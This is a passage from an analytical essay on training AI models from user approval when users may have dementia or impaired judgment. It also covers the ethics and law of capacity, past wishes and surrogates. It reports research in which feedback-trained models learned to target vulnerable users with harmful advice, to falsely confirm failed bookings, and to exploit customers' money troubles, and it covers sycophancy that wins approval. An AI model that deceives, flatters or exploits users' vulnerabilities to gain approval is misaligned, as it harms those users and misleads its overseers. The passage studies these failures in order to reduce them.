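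Hosseini and colleagues leave context-dependent trust to future work. They describe an earlier method by Czempin and colleagues (2025) that lets each annotator's β depend on the situation, but it too relies on a trusted set of labels to choose the final model. Estimating trust separately for more subjects also requires more anchors, and someone must decide which subject each label belongs to. This is difficult because a thumbs-up doesn't record what the rater was judging.

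Another option is to train a separate reward model for each kind of rater. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups annotators who tend to agree and models each group's perspective, because a single majority label can be misleading on subjective tasks. The father would form one group and his proxies another. If the developer has recorded who supplied each label, they don't need to infer the groups.

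Separate models keep the father's preferences from disappearing into an average, but his model would have far fewer labels and therefore more random error. The developer also still has to decide which model to use for which question. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) suggests that, on subjective tasks, researchers could give higher quality scores to annotators who are from minority groups or more sensitive to the issue. A developer could similarly give self-reports more weight on questions of taste. The developer would then be deciding explicitly whose view counts, a decision that is also made, less visibly, when raters are scored by agreement. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of data annotation, argues that common agreement measures reward teams for removing people who dissent.

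### Disagreement as a reason for caution

A developer who can't tell which rater is right could treat disagreement as uncertainty and make the assistant more cautious. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) reduces an action's reward when annotators' ratings of it vary widely or when several copies of the model estimate its value differently. With this method, systems in grid worlds and simulated robot tasks exploited a flawed reward up to 93.6% less often. However, the three annotators were simulated, and the method assumes that the reward is likely to be less accurate where disagreement is greater.

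Suppose the father, daughter and nurse rate the singing group 9, 4 and 5 out of 10, and all three rate a quiet afternoon 5. The singing group has the higher average, 6 against 5. A simple version of discounting subtracts one standard deviation from each average, which lowers the singing group to 3.4 and leaves the quiet afternoon at 5, so the assistant recommends staying at home. The father's high rating counts against the outing because it increases the spread. If he rated it 7 instead of 9, the discounted score would rise to 3.8.

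Under this rule, a single doubtful relative could block almost anything. Missing one Saturday may not matter much, but an assistant that applies the rule every week would keep him from something he loves for as long as his daughter has doubts.

The rule can also apply too little caution. If the father stops answering and both proxies rate the singing group 4, the remaining raters agree, so the method gives full weight to a score five points below his own.

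For medicines, the cautious choice seems to be the pill organiser with weekly checks. With the values in the earlier example, the checks improve the father's outcome by 0.5 points if he would take his tablets correctly on only half the days on his own, but worsen it by 0.7 points if he would manage on nine days in ten. He and his daughter might disagree just as strongly in both cases, so how strongly they disagree doesn't indicate whether caution would help him. Where a missed dose would do little harm, a short trial in which he manages alone and someone counts the leftover tablets would be more informative.

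## Training on approval from users whose judgment is compromised

Using reliability weights and anchor questions means assuming that a rater's mistakes are fixed before training begins. That is reasonable for contractors who rate a queue of replies, but less so when an assistant learns from its own users' ratings, because users are rating what the assistant has just told them, and the conversation often contains clues about which reply will please them.

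### Copying an error and exploiting one

Suppose 100 people ask an assistant whether they can manage their medicines alone, and none can do it safely. Of these, 98 know they have been missing tablets. They press thumbs-up if the reply recommends help and thumbs-down if it tells them they will be fine. The other two have impaired insight and do the opposite.

| How the assistant replies | Thumbs-up from the 98 | Thumbs-up from the two | Total |
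|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends help to everyone | 98 | 0 | 98 |
| Reassures everyone | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Recommends help to the 98 and reassures the two | 98 | 2 | 100 |

An assistant can reply differently to different people. If the two users write in a recognisably different way from the rest, such as by insisting that nothing is wrong, the policy in the last row earns the most approval. The other 98 users' ratings don't prevent this, because they belong to different conversations. If the assistant had to give everyone the same reply, those 98 ratings would outweigh the two mistaken ones. The mistaken ratings would then be a passive error, which would make the reward slightly less accurate and do little else.

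Nobody has to intend this. Training makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned approval in conversations of that kind, and this can happen even if very few users are mistaken, as long as there are enough examples to learn from. Weighting raters by agreement offers little protection, since usually only one person rates a private conversation. By contrast, the strain that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suspect in paid raters would produce a passive error, because a prompt contains no information about the mood of the contractor who will judge the reply.

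A starting model that rarely agrees with false beliefs gives some protection, because a rare behaviour grows slowly at first. In the formula from Shapira and colleagues, the increase in agreement with a false belief includes the factor p(1 − p), where p is the share of the starting model's replies that agree with it. This factor is 0.25 if half the replies agree and about 0.01 if one in a hundred does.

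Repeated training can gradually remove this protection. Suppose a reassuring reply scores one point higher than an honest one, and each round penalizes drift from the previous round's model with a strength of 1. If the model originally gave the reassuring reply 1% of the time, it would give it 2.7% of the time after one round and 60% after five.

### A demonstration with simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed early on, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, that training can produce this kind of targeting. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training and almost always behaved well. In each round, it talked to users simulated by other language models, which gave its replies a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers then trained it on those ratings, and repeated this until approval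 stopped rising.

The conversations covered therapy-style support, travel bookings, advice about risky choices, and politics. At first, all the simulated users gave feedback that rewarded harmful replies in some situations. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. In the booking task, the tool failed without the user seeing it, and users tended to give a thumbs-down when told about the error, so the assistant learned to tell them the booking had gone through.

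Realistically, not everyone can be won over like this, especially in therapy, where many people value hard truths. The researchers therefore divided the therapy users into two groups. One group's background descriptions implied that its members were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and these users approved when it encouraged harmful wishes such as drug use. The other group came across as independent and approved of sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were in the susceptible group, the trained model encouraged harmful behaviour in those users and advised the rest appropriately. This still happened when the descriptions no longer said that the susceptible users were gullible, so the model could identify them from other cues in the text.

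After training with 2% susceptible users, the model scored no differently from the original on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity, presumably because few test prompts contained the cues that set off the harmful behaviour. The model's written reasoning wasn't a reliable warning either, because it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on standard tests, which could have persuaded a developer that the problem was solved. Having another AI model remove harmful conversations before training worked better in some settings. In the booking task, however, it stopped the false confirmations but the assistant began talking users out of booking, which is harder to spot.

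Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward for replies that agree with the user. They derive the smallest penalty that keeps the trained model from agreeing with false beliefs more often than the original model did. This acts directly on the cause, but using it requires knowing which beliefs are false.

The experiment shows that targeting can emerge from ordinary training on approval, but not how often it happens in practice. No real users took part. The researchers decided how susceptible users would respond, and an AI model wrote descriptions that made such users fairly easy to recognise. Someone with dementia may give subtler clues, or none in a short conversation. Harmful behaviour also rose sharply in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, so the result was not limited to one small model.

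### Evidence from newer models

No one seems to have published a repeat of this experiment on a model from 2025 or 2026. The nearest counterpart with real users is *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, from Meta (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained a reward model to predict which replies from the Meta AI chatbot would receive a heart emoji. Only about one message in a thousand did. They then used rewards for helpfulness and safety to train three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. For two of the versions, they also gave some weight to predicted hearts.

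In live tests, hearts rose by 9.7% with the lower weight and 28% with the higher one. Helpfulness scores fell more with the higher weight, and both versions scored somewhat lower on safety. The most visible change was a more positive and bubbly tone. Training pushed too far produced repeated sign-offs such as "Bye! Sending Love!" The reward model also sometimes gave appropriate refusals low scores, because users rarely send hearts after a refusal.

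Training on real approval can make replies more popular without making them more helpful. An overall count of hearts can't show whether vulnerable users gave a disproportionate share of the additional hearts. This is worth checking because Han and colleagues found that hearts were concentrated in a few kinds of conversation, including ones where people bond with the AI.

At least one current model can use a person's vulnerability to steer their choice. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, tested 15 models as customer-service assistants in 540 everyday scenarios. They recorded which of two options each model recommended, then gave it a hidden instruction to promote the other one. In one scenario, an airline customer who said money was extremely tight asked whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. A model that had always recommended the refund now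 recommended the voucher, and gave the customer's lack of money as the reason.

Fourteen of the 15 models promoted the hidden goal, and 12 used customers' distress or money troubles to do it. The exception, GPT-6.1-sol, promoted the goal in at most 2.1% of its replies. To measure how customers' disclosures affected the models, the researchers paired each one with a message that stated the opposite, such as that money was not an issue. Among the nine open-source models, the hidden goal increased exploitation by 10.4 percentage points more for customers with money troubles than for their counterparts, and by 6.7 points more for anxious customers. The increase was smaller for customers who admitted knowing little about the subject than for their counterparts, and having nobody to ask made no difference.

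The results show that most of the models could recognise a vulnerability and use it, which is the skill that targeting requires. Because the models were told to do this, the results don't show that training on approval had taught them to exploit anyone. GPT-6.1-sol shows that a capable model need not exploit a vulnerability even when told to.

None of the disclosures concerned memory loss or dementia, and this gap also matters for monitoring. Jiang and colleagues trained detectors that identified exploitative replies with 79% accuracy, but they did worse on kinds of vulnerability missing from their training data. A detector trained on cases of anxiety and debt might therefore miss a reply that exploits a user's poor memory.

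### Approval in real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for "disempowerment potential" in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. They used Claude models to classify the conversations so that nobody had to read them. A conversation had this potential if it might distort the user's beliefs about reality, replace the user's moral judgment with the assistant's, or lead the user to hand over decisions that ought to reflect their own values.

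Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). Moderate or severe risk of any kind appeared in roughly 5% of conversations about healthcare and wellness, but under 1% of those about software. It was also more common when users showed signs of vulnerability, such as being isolated or in crisis. About one in 300 conversations showed severe vulnerability.

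To study approval, Sharma and colleagues analyzed a second set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

The researchers then looked at conversations in which the harm seemed to have happened. Approval was still above average when users appeared to have adopted a false belief, but well below average when they appeared to have acted or judged against their own values. These last users often expressed regret. Some had sent a message that Claude had drafted and afterwards felt that "it wasn't me".

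The way the researchers identified these cases explains part of the contrast. Someone who comes back to complain about advice is unlikely to press thumbs-up, while the signs of a false belief included remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", which satisfied users are more likely to make. A person who adopted a false belief and left without commenting would not appear in either group.

Even so, the contrast shows that user ratings can correct a harm the user has noticed, but not a false belief the user still holds, because that user will give a thumbs-up. Extending this to dementia is only an analogy, but a worrying one. Suppose the father follows the assistant's advice to manage alone and misses half his tablets. To correct his rating, he would have to notice the missed tablets, remember where the advice came from and return to the conversation. Impaired insight could prevent the first step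 and memory loss the other two, so his original thumbs-up would stand.

The study can't show that the harmful parts of a conversation caused the approval. Each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful reply. Users choose whether to leave a rating, and those who do may not be typical. The classifier's label was within one level of a human judge's more than 95% of the time, but that is a fairly lenient standard on a scale with only four levels, from "none" to "severe". Disempowerment potential in the rated conversations rose during 2025, and the researchers couldn't tell whether this was because the models had changed, the users had changed, or people had become more willing to confide in an AI.

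Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a reward model would favour disempowering replies, as users did. They wrote 360 prompts especially likely to elicit such replies and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times. They then used a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies to pick the best reply from samples of increasing size. If the reward model favoured or penalised disempowering replies, their share of the chosen replies should have risen or fallen as the samples grew, but it changed little.

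That is better than the raw ratings would suggest, since a model trained only on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings might well have favoured disempowering replies. But training with a reward model that doesn't penalize a harm won't remove it. The prompts were artificial, and the AI grader that decided which replies were disempowering was sometimes inconsistent, which could have hidden a modest preference in either direction.

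### Flattery and judgment

Experiments can settle whether a flattering reply itself wins approval, which the Claude ratings leave open. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first compared 11 AI models with people and found that the models endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. The models also sided with the writer in 51% of 2,000 Reddit forum posts where readers had decided that the writer was in the wrong.

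They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dispute and read a reply that either supported or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI model that did one or the other. People who talked to the supportive model felt about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and were half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated its replies as better, trusted it more and were more likely to say they would use it again.

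The imagined disputes are stronger evidence that flattery damages judgment, because outsiders had already decided who was at fault. No outsiders had judged the real conflicts, and some of those participants may have been right not to back down. The experiments also had no neutral reply for comparison, so the gap between flattering and critical replies could come partly from people giving lower ratings to a model that criticised them. Training depends on the size of the gap, though, because a reward model learns from the difference between two replies.

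The participants were ordinary adults, and the effects held after the researchers controlled for personality, demographics and attitudes to AI. Believing that a reply came from an AI rather than a person lowered people's trust in it but did not make it less persuasive. A flattering reply can therefore impair the judgment of the person about to rate it, even if that person has no illness. Dementia may make a difference afterwards, since a healthy user is more likely to reconsider the next day.

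### How approval misled a launch decision

User ratings were one of the training signals for the GPT-4o update that OpenAI released and withdrew in April 2025, and they also helped the company decide whether to release it. According to OpenAI, its standard evaluations generally looked good and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it, but some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. The company had no launch test for sycophancy, and it went ahead because of the positive signals from users. A trial of this kind can miss a bias in the training data, as can a test on held-out labels, because users who reward flattery will also like the flattering model.

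OpenAI said that the decision to launch was wrong. It said it would add tests for sycophancy, treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, and take testers' impressions seriously even when the numbers looked good. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had also promised changes to its training techniques. These commitments were sensible, but giving more weight to expert testers works only if they can recognise a good reply.

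### Can experts replace these users?

Expert annotators don't share the user's mistaken belief, and they are harder for a model to target than users are. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will judge its reply, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general.

But experts may not agree with one another. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 AI replies to invented messages about mental health. The replies came from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2, and the psychiatrists didn't know which model had written each one. After practising with the scales together for 90 minutes, each psychiatrist rated every reply from 1 to 5 on eight factors. The researchers then interviewed them about their reasons.

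Agreement was poor on every factor. The table gives the intraclass correlation for some of them, first for a single psychiatrist and then for the average of all three.

| Factor | One psychiatrist | Average of three |
|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| Severity of harm | 0.19 | 0.41 |
| Empathy | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| Active listening | 0.30 | 0.56 |
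| All factors together | 0.27 | 0.53 |

By the standard formula for averaging raters, about eight psychiatrists would have to rate each reply to reach an overall reliability of 0.75, and more than 30 to reach it for boundaries. The average would then be stable, but it would still combine conflicting opinions.

The low figures for harm may partly reflect how little the replies differed, since the psychiatrists' harm ratings were typically only about half a point from their shared average. The paper describes 5 as the best score on every factor but later treats high harm scores as a sign of greater danger. This makes it hard to tell whether the psychiatrist who gave the highest harm scores thought the replies were the most dangerous or the safest.

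The disagreement is much clearer on boundaries, the factor that covered how well a reply explained the limits of an AI. One psychiatrist, Expert C, gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2 because they did not state outright that the adviser was an AI and not a professional. Expert A was satisfied if a reply did not pretend to be therapy and suggested professional help. Expert C gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 replies that Expert A gave a 4. Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement, was −0.20 for this factor, below the zero expected by chance.

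In the interviews, each psychiatrist described a different priority. Expert A asked first whether a reply could hurt someone. Expert B worried that a safe but cold reply would drive people away before they sought help. Expert C thought that a reply could suit one culture and be wrong for another, and that an AI that knows so little about its users should state its limits. All three positions are reasonable, and more practice with the rating scales probably wouldn't reconcile them.

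The psychiatrists tended to disagree more where the stakes were higher. Jafari and colleagues emphasise replies that risked supporting suicidal thoughts, where ratings differed from the group's average by 0.60 points. The figure was the same for replies that risked reinforcing hallucinations and lowest, at 0.46, for replies about attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder. This gap is small, so the psychiatrists disagreed a good deal about every kind of reply.

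The study had only three raters, all trained in the United States, so it can't show how common such disagreement is. Each psychiatrist also rated each reply only once, so some of the variation may come from raters who would have scored the same reply differently on another day, though that can't explain a rater who gives the same score to 92% of replies.

Like any constant bias, Expert C's strictness would cancel out in comparisons between two replies without disclaimers, but it would lower almost every reply's score when replies are rated singly. Averaging Expert A's mean score for boundaries (3.8) with Expert C's (2.1) gives about 3, which reflects neither expert's standard.

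Jafari and colleagues recommend asking experts to state their priorities before they start, and keeping ratings based on different priorities separate. A developer would still have to choose between those sets of ratings. Suppose the assistant advises the father to ask his pharmacist about a pill organiser. Expert A would probably approve, but Expert C would probably mark the reply down for not mentioning that it came from an AI. Both could agree that he should not stop taking his tablets, but neither could tell from the text whether he can manage them or whether he has a daughter who visits on Sundays.

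## When the person's own report should come first

A psychiatrist who sees only the text of a reply knows too little about the father to judge it. The relatives and nurses who know him well tend to rate his life lower than he does. There are three reasons to put his own report first. They apply to different questions, and none covers everything a thumbs-up might mean.

### What the person has authority over

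The father's own report should come first when the question is about his present experience, such as whether his hip hurts, whether the soup is too salty or whether he is enjoying the singing group. He might misunderstand the question or answer out of politeness, but he can't be wrong about his enjoyment in the way he can be wrong about how many tablets he took. This authority covers only the present, because his reports about last month depend on his memory and his forecasts about next month depend on his judgment. A daughter who has watched him come home miserable from three coach trips may know better than he does whether he would like a fourth.

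Another reason is that other people are poor judges of a person's inner states. Engel and colleagues, for example, cite evidence that proxies sometimes fail to recognise pain. The father's report only has to be more accurate than the alternatives, so the argument fails for a particular question or a particular man if evidence shows that an alternative is more accurate.

The remaining reason is that adults have a claim to direct their own lives even when they judge badly. People marry unwisely and ignore good medical advice, and their families can argue with them but not overrule them. If the father would rather sort his own tablets and accept some risk, his preference counts because the life at risk is his. This may entitle him to decide who fills the pill organiser, but it doesn't ensure that he will fill it correctly.

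| Question | Why his answer should lead | When it stops leading |
|---|---|---|
| Does your hip hurt? | The question is about his experience, and others may miss the pain | He can't understand the question or respond to it |
| Do you enjoy the singing group? | The question is about his experience | The question is about the distant past or the future |
| Can you manage your tablets? | No special reason | A practical test gives a better answer from the start |
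| Who should sort your tablets? | It is his life | He can't make this decision, even with help |

Delayed harm shows why the reasons need to be kept separate. Suppose the father has heart failure, and the tablet that clears excess fluid from his body often makes him leave singing to use the toilet. An assistant tells him he can skip it on Saturdays, and he presses thumbs-up after a pleasant afternoon. His rating is accurate about the afternoon, but he gave it before any fluid had time to build up, so his enjoyment is no evidence that the advice was safe. If he understood the danger and still preferred to skip the tablet on Saturdays, his claim to run his own life would be a reason to let him take the risk.

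In very severe dementia, a person may no longer understand any question about how they feel, and clinicians have to rely on behaviour. The PAINAD scale for pain in advanced dementia, for example, scores breathing, vocal sounds, facial expression, body language and how hard the person is to console from 0 to 2 each. Nobody knows exactly when self-report stops working, and it may fail only temporarily. *Self-reported quality of life in progressive cognitive decline* (2025), a commentary on methods in health economics, notes that EQ-5D answers are often unstable on retest in moderate to severe dementia, and that attention in Lewy body dementia can change dramatically within hours.

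### Capacity for one decision at a time

In England and Wales, whether the father gets to decide depends on whether he has the capacity to make that decision at that time. The Mental Capacity Act 2005 presumes that he does. Neither a diagnosis of dementia nor an unwise choice is enough to rebut that presumption, and others must take all practicable steps to help him decide before treating him as unable to.

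Under the Act, a person lacks capacity for a decision if an impairment of the mind or brain makes them unable to do any one of the following:

- understand the relevant information
- retain it
- use or weigh it
- communicate a decision.

Retaining the information for a short time can be enough. The father could have had capacity during the conversation even if he forgot all of it by supper.

Suppose the decision is who should fill his pill organiser. A nurse explains what the tablets are for, tells him that six doses were left over last week, and describes what could happen and what help is available. He can repeat all of this, but he insists that the six tablets must be someone else's mistake because he never forgets. Impaired insight interferes with using the information, because he can't weigh a risk he doesn't believe applies to him.

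The Act does not mention insight, and a poor score on an awareness questionnaire wouldn't settle whether he can make this decision, especially when half the score comes from his daughter's answers. The assessor has to ask him about these tablets and this decision. He may still have no difficulty choosing between the singing group and a quiet afternoon, or saying whom he would trust to help him.

The legal test gives a yes or no for each decision, on the balance of probabilities, rather than a reliability weight. A developer who gave all the father's labels a lower weight because he "lacks capacity to manage medicines" would be generalising from one decision to others, which the Act forbids.

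### Best interests and supported decisions

If the father lacks capacity to make the decision, someone else must make it in his best interests. The Act requires that person to involve him as far as possible, to consider his past and present wishes, feelings, beliefs and values, and to consult the people who care for him. It doesn't rank these considerations.

The UK Supreme Court held in *Aintree v James* (2013) that the purpose of the best-interests test is to consider matters from the patient's point of view, and some judges have relied heavily on this principle. In *Wye Valley NHS Trust v Mr B* (2015), a 73-year-old man with a long-standing mental illness refused to let surgeons amputate a badly infected leg. He lacked capacity, and without the operation he was likely to die. The judge still declined to authorise it, giving great weight to the man's wishes and to what surgery against his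 will would do to him.

Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (2006), by contrast, recognises that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others in all aspects of life, and obliges states to give them the support they need to exercise it. The committee that monitors the treaty went further in its *General Comment No. 1* (2014), concluding that states must replace substitute decision-making with supported decision-making and that a deficit in mental capacity never justifies removing someone's legal capacity. Under the comment, if significant efforts fail to establish what a person wants, others should act on the best interpretation of the person's will and preferences rather than on their best interests.

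In practice, under both approaches, someone would sit down with the father at his best time of day, with his own tablets on the table, and perhaps try an alarm or simpler packaging. The approaches differ if he has had all this help and still insists on managing alone. A best-interests decision-maker could then overrule him, but the committee's reading doesn't allow anyone to do so on the ground that he lacks mental capacity.

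Freeman and colleagues (2015) objected in *Reversing hard won victories in the name of human rights* that the committee's position could harm the health of people with mental disabilities, or even lead to their deaths. The committee's supporters worry that "best interests" lets relatives and professionals impose their own caution. That worry has some basis, since carers often underestimate what people with dementia can do. Freeman and colleagues' objection is strongest when the harm would be grave and irreversible, as with a double dose of a blood thinner, and much weaker when the decision is about company, food or bedtime.

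The psychiatrist George Szmukler has pointed out that a person's will and preferences can conflict. The father may prefer to skip his tablets today, even though he has been determined for decades to live to see his grandchildren grow up. An instruction to respect both does not resolve the conflict.

### Past wishes and present ones

Ronald Dworkin's *Life's Dominion* (1993) contains the best-known argument for giving priority to a person's past wishes. It concerns Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's whom Andrew Firlik, a medical student, had described in a journal. She read mysteries but jumped at random from page to page, painted much the same picture each time, and was one of the happiest people Firlik had known. Dworkin imagines that before her illness she signed a document refusing treatment for any other life-threatening disease if she developed Alzheimer's. She might now catch pneumonia,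 which antibiotics would probably cure.

Dworkin distinguishes experiential interests from critical interests. Experiential interests are interests in having pleasant experiences and avoiding unpleasant ones. Critical interests are interests in having a life that goes well by one's own standards, for example by raising children well, doing worthwhile work or keeping one's dignity. Margo can no longer think about her life as a whole, but Dworkin argues that she still has critical interests because the way a life ends affects how good it was.

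Dworkin then argues that autonomy matters because it lets people shape their lives by their own convictions, including unwise ones. Margo has lost the general ability to do this, so her autonomy is expressed by her earlier decision rather than her present wishes. Dworkin calls the continuing authority of that decision precedent autonomy. He accepts that there may be other good reasons to give her the antibiotics, but holds that doing so would still violate her autonomy.

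Rebecca Dresser replied in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995) that many people take life as it comes and don't judge it as a single story. Those who sign such documents usually know little about living with dementia, and may expect to be miserable but turn out to be content. A competent patient who refuses antibiotics can listen to the doctor and change her mind, but Margo can't reconsider what she signed. Dresser also questions whether the document should bind Margo if her memory and personality have changed so much that she is arguably a different person. She thinks carers should act on Margo's current interests, which means treating the pneumonia.

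Agnieszka Jaworska's *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999) challenges Dworkin's claim that people like Margo have lost the basis of autonomy. Jaworska argues that many people with Alzheimer's disease can still value things, which is more than wanting them. Someone who wants a biscuit won't mind if the craving passes, but someone who values scientific work thinks it would be a mistake to stop caring about it, and their self-respect depends on it. This kind of valuing does not require a grasp of one's whole life, so it can outlast much of a person's memory.

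One of Jaworska's examples is Dr B, a man with Alzheimer's who took part in a psychologist's research. He cared about the project as serious scientific work and dismissed the games at his day centre as filler. He might need other people to work out how to act on his values, but the values were his own. Jaworska holds that carers should respect such current values even where they conflict with earlier ones.

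The father's singing group is a test of all three views. Suppose that before his illness he wrote to his daughter that she must never let anyone sit him in a circle to sing old songs, because he would find it humiliating. He now goes every Saturday and comes home beaming.

On Dworkin's view, the answer depends on what the letter was about. If the father only expected to be bored, he mispredicted his experiences. If being a private and dignified man was central to how he wanted to live, the letter expresses a critical interest, and his daughter has a reason to keep him at home. But keeping him at home would take away the best afternoon of his week for the sake of a standard he has forgotten. Dworkin could say that compassion outweighs the letter here, but then he would no longer be deciding the case by precedent autonomy.

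On Dresser's view, he should be allowed to sing, which seems right. But by the same reasoning, a man who avoided meat on principle for sixty years should just as readily be allowed the bacon sandwiches he now enjoys in his care home, and many families would hesitate over that.

On Jaworska's view, the decision depends on whether the father values the singing or only enjoys it. If he simply brightens when the music starts, her argument gives no reason to set the letter aside, and the disagreement between Dworkin and Dresser remains. But if he is proud of holding the bass line and feels that he would be letting the others down by staying away, he values the singing, and his present view should prevail over the letter. Of the three, this test is the most useful for someone who has to decide what happens on Saturday, because it gives them something to ask him about. A thumbs-up isn't enough to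 tell, since people press the same button for things they like and things they value.

English law does not fully adopt any of these positions. The letter about singing would be one past wish to consider among others. A valid advance decision to refuse medical treatment is binding, but it stops being valid if the person has since done something clearly inconsistent with it. The Act does not specify whether this includes things the person did after losing capacity, which is close to what Dworkin and Dresser disagree about.

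### How well surrogates predict choices

Most people leave no letter, so anyone who wants to follow their past wishes has to reconstruct them. In medical ethics, substituted judgment means making the decision the patient would have made, and the person who makes it is called a surrogate. *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) reviews tests of how well surrogates do this.

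*How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* describes how studies tested surrogates' predictions. Patients read hypothetical scenarios in which they could no longer decide for themselves, such as a coma after a stroke, and said which treatments they would want. Their surrogates separately predicted those answers. Across the 16 studies, which covered 151 scenarios, 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs and 19,526 paired answers, surrogates were right 68% of the time.

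Results for dementia and similar conditions are much the same. In the studies listed by *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, median agreement was 71%, and the middle half of the results fell between 64% and 75%. The full range was 33% to 100%.

An accuracy of 68% or 71% means little without knowing how often a stranger would be right. In a later study of stroke with the same main title, *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, surrogates predicted the patient's answer about an emergency clot-dissolving drug correctly in 192 of 200 pairs, or 96%. But 195 of the patients wanted the drug, so a stranger who always guessed "yes" would have done slightly better. Kappa, which allows for chance agreement, was only 0.18.

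The evidence conflicts on whether more discussion within families makes surrogates more accurate. According to *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate*, the 2006 review found that surrogates were no more accurate if they had discussed treatment with the patient beforehand, or if the patient had chosen them. *I Wish I Knew* reports that such discussions mainly make surrogates less likely to answer "don't know", which suggests that they become more confident but not much more accurate.

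A more structured conversation may work better. *Promoting advance planning for health care and research among older adults* describes a trial by Barrio-Cantalejo and colleagues that randomly assigned 171 pairs to three groups. In one group, a nurse gave each pair an information session and encouraged them to discuss particular medical scenarios. Surrogates in that group were right 84.5% of the time, compared with about 50% and 58% in the other two. These surrogates answered the questionnaire after discussing similar scenarios, so the result doesn't show how much they would remember if the decision arose years later.

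Some errors may come from surrogates' own attitudes. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* found that people believed they should follow their partner's wishes but couldn't entirely put their own aside. It also suggests that differences in attitudes to risk could explain some wrong predictions. Other surrogates may not be trying to predict what the patient would choose. *Prediction of life-story narrative* cites a study in which 78% of surrogates focused more on the patient's wellbeing than on the patient's preferences.

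This also limits what a better prediction could achieve. Researchers have proposed patient preference predictors, algorithms that would estimate which treatment an incapacitated patient would choose. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 experienced surrogates, of whom 21 supported the idea. The other five said they wouldn't use one because they had decided according to the patient's best interests. A common theme was that surrogates should determine how decisions are made, rather than the patient's predicted preferences.

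Researchers calculated all these accuracy figures by treating the answer a patient gives in advance, while still competent, as the correct one. They have little choice, because they can't ask someone in a coma. But in dementia, this method assumes that Dworkin's side of the argument is right. A surrogate could predict every answer Margo gave before her illness and still not know what she wants now.

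### Decisions about joining a trial

The same problem arises when researchers recruit people who can't consent. *Development of a decision support intervention for family members* explains that a relative must then decide based on what the person's wishes and feelings about the study would be or, in a drug trial, on their "presumed will". Very few people have discussed these wishes with their families.

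In the stroke study, relatives acting as surrogates were especially poor at predicting whether patients would join a trial. Of the 200 patients, 43 said they would join a standard randomised trial of a new treatment, and surrogates correctly identified only nine of them. Surrogates would have kept the other 34 out and enrolled 18 people who didn't want to take part. For an adaptive trial, whose design changes as results come in, the published figures imply that surrogates and patients agreed about 49% of the time. Kappa was −0.02, so agreement was no better than chance. These were hypothetical stroke decisions, and relatives of someone with dementia may have had longer to learn the person's views.

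*Reasons for nonparticipation in the Valuing Active Life in Dementia* gives a little evidence about real refusals in dementia. Researchers interviewed ten family carers who had turned down a trial of occupational therapy. The carer had led the decision in seven cases, and the person with dementia had in two. Six carers said the person had no interest in research. They may well be right, but the interviewers heard this only from the carers, so the study can't show how many of the people with dementia would have liked to take part.

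People who lack capacity keep some control even after a relative has agreed. For most research other than drug trials, the Mental Capacity Act bars researchers from doing anything to which the person appears to object, unless it protects them from harm or relieves discomfort. Pulling an arm away counts as an objection. A present objection takes priority over the relative's prediction and any past wish, and the person doesn't have to explain it.

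### Official guidance on proxy reports

Official guidance generally puts self-report first, but differs on what to do when it isn't available. In its 2009 guidance on patient-reported outcomes, the US Food and Drug Administration discouraged drug companies from using proxy reports to support claims about their products. For patients who can't answer, it recommended asking observers only about events or behaviour they can see.

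Matza, Patrick and colleagues (2013) gave similar advice about children for a task force of ISPOR, an international society for health economics and outcomes research. They recommended that informants report what they can observe, as far as possible, rather than guess at feelings. Applied to dementia, this would mean asking a daughter how often her father winced when he stood up, not how much pain he was in.

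The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service in England on which treatments to fund, is more permissive. Its manual states that quality-of-life ratings should come directly from people with the condition, or from their carers if that isn't possible. NICE needs a rating for every stage of an illness, including stages at which people can't answer, and it prefers the EQ-5D, a questionnaire that covers pain and anxiety. It therefore accepts carers' answers about pain and anxiety, which are among the things carers are least able to judge.

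### The lecanemab appraisal

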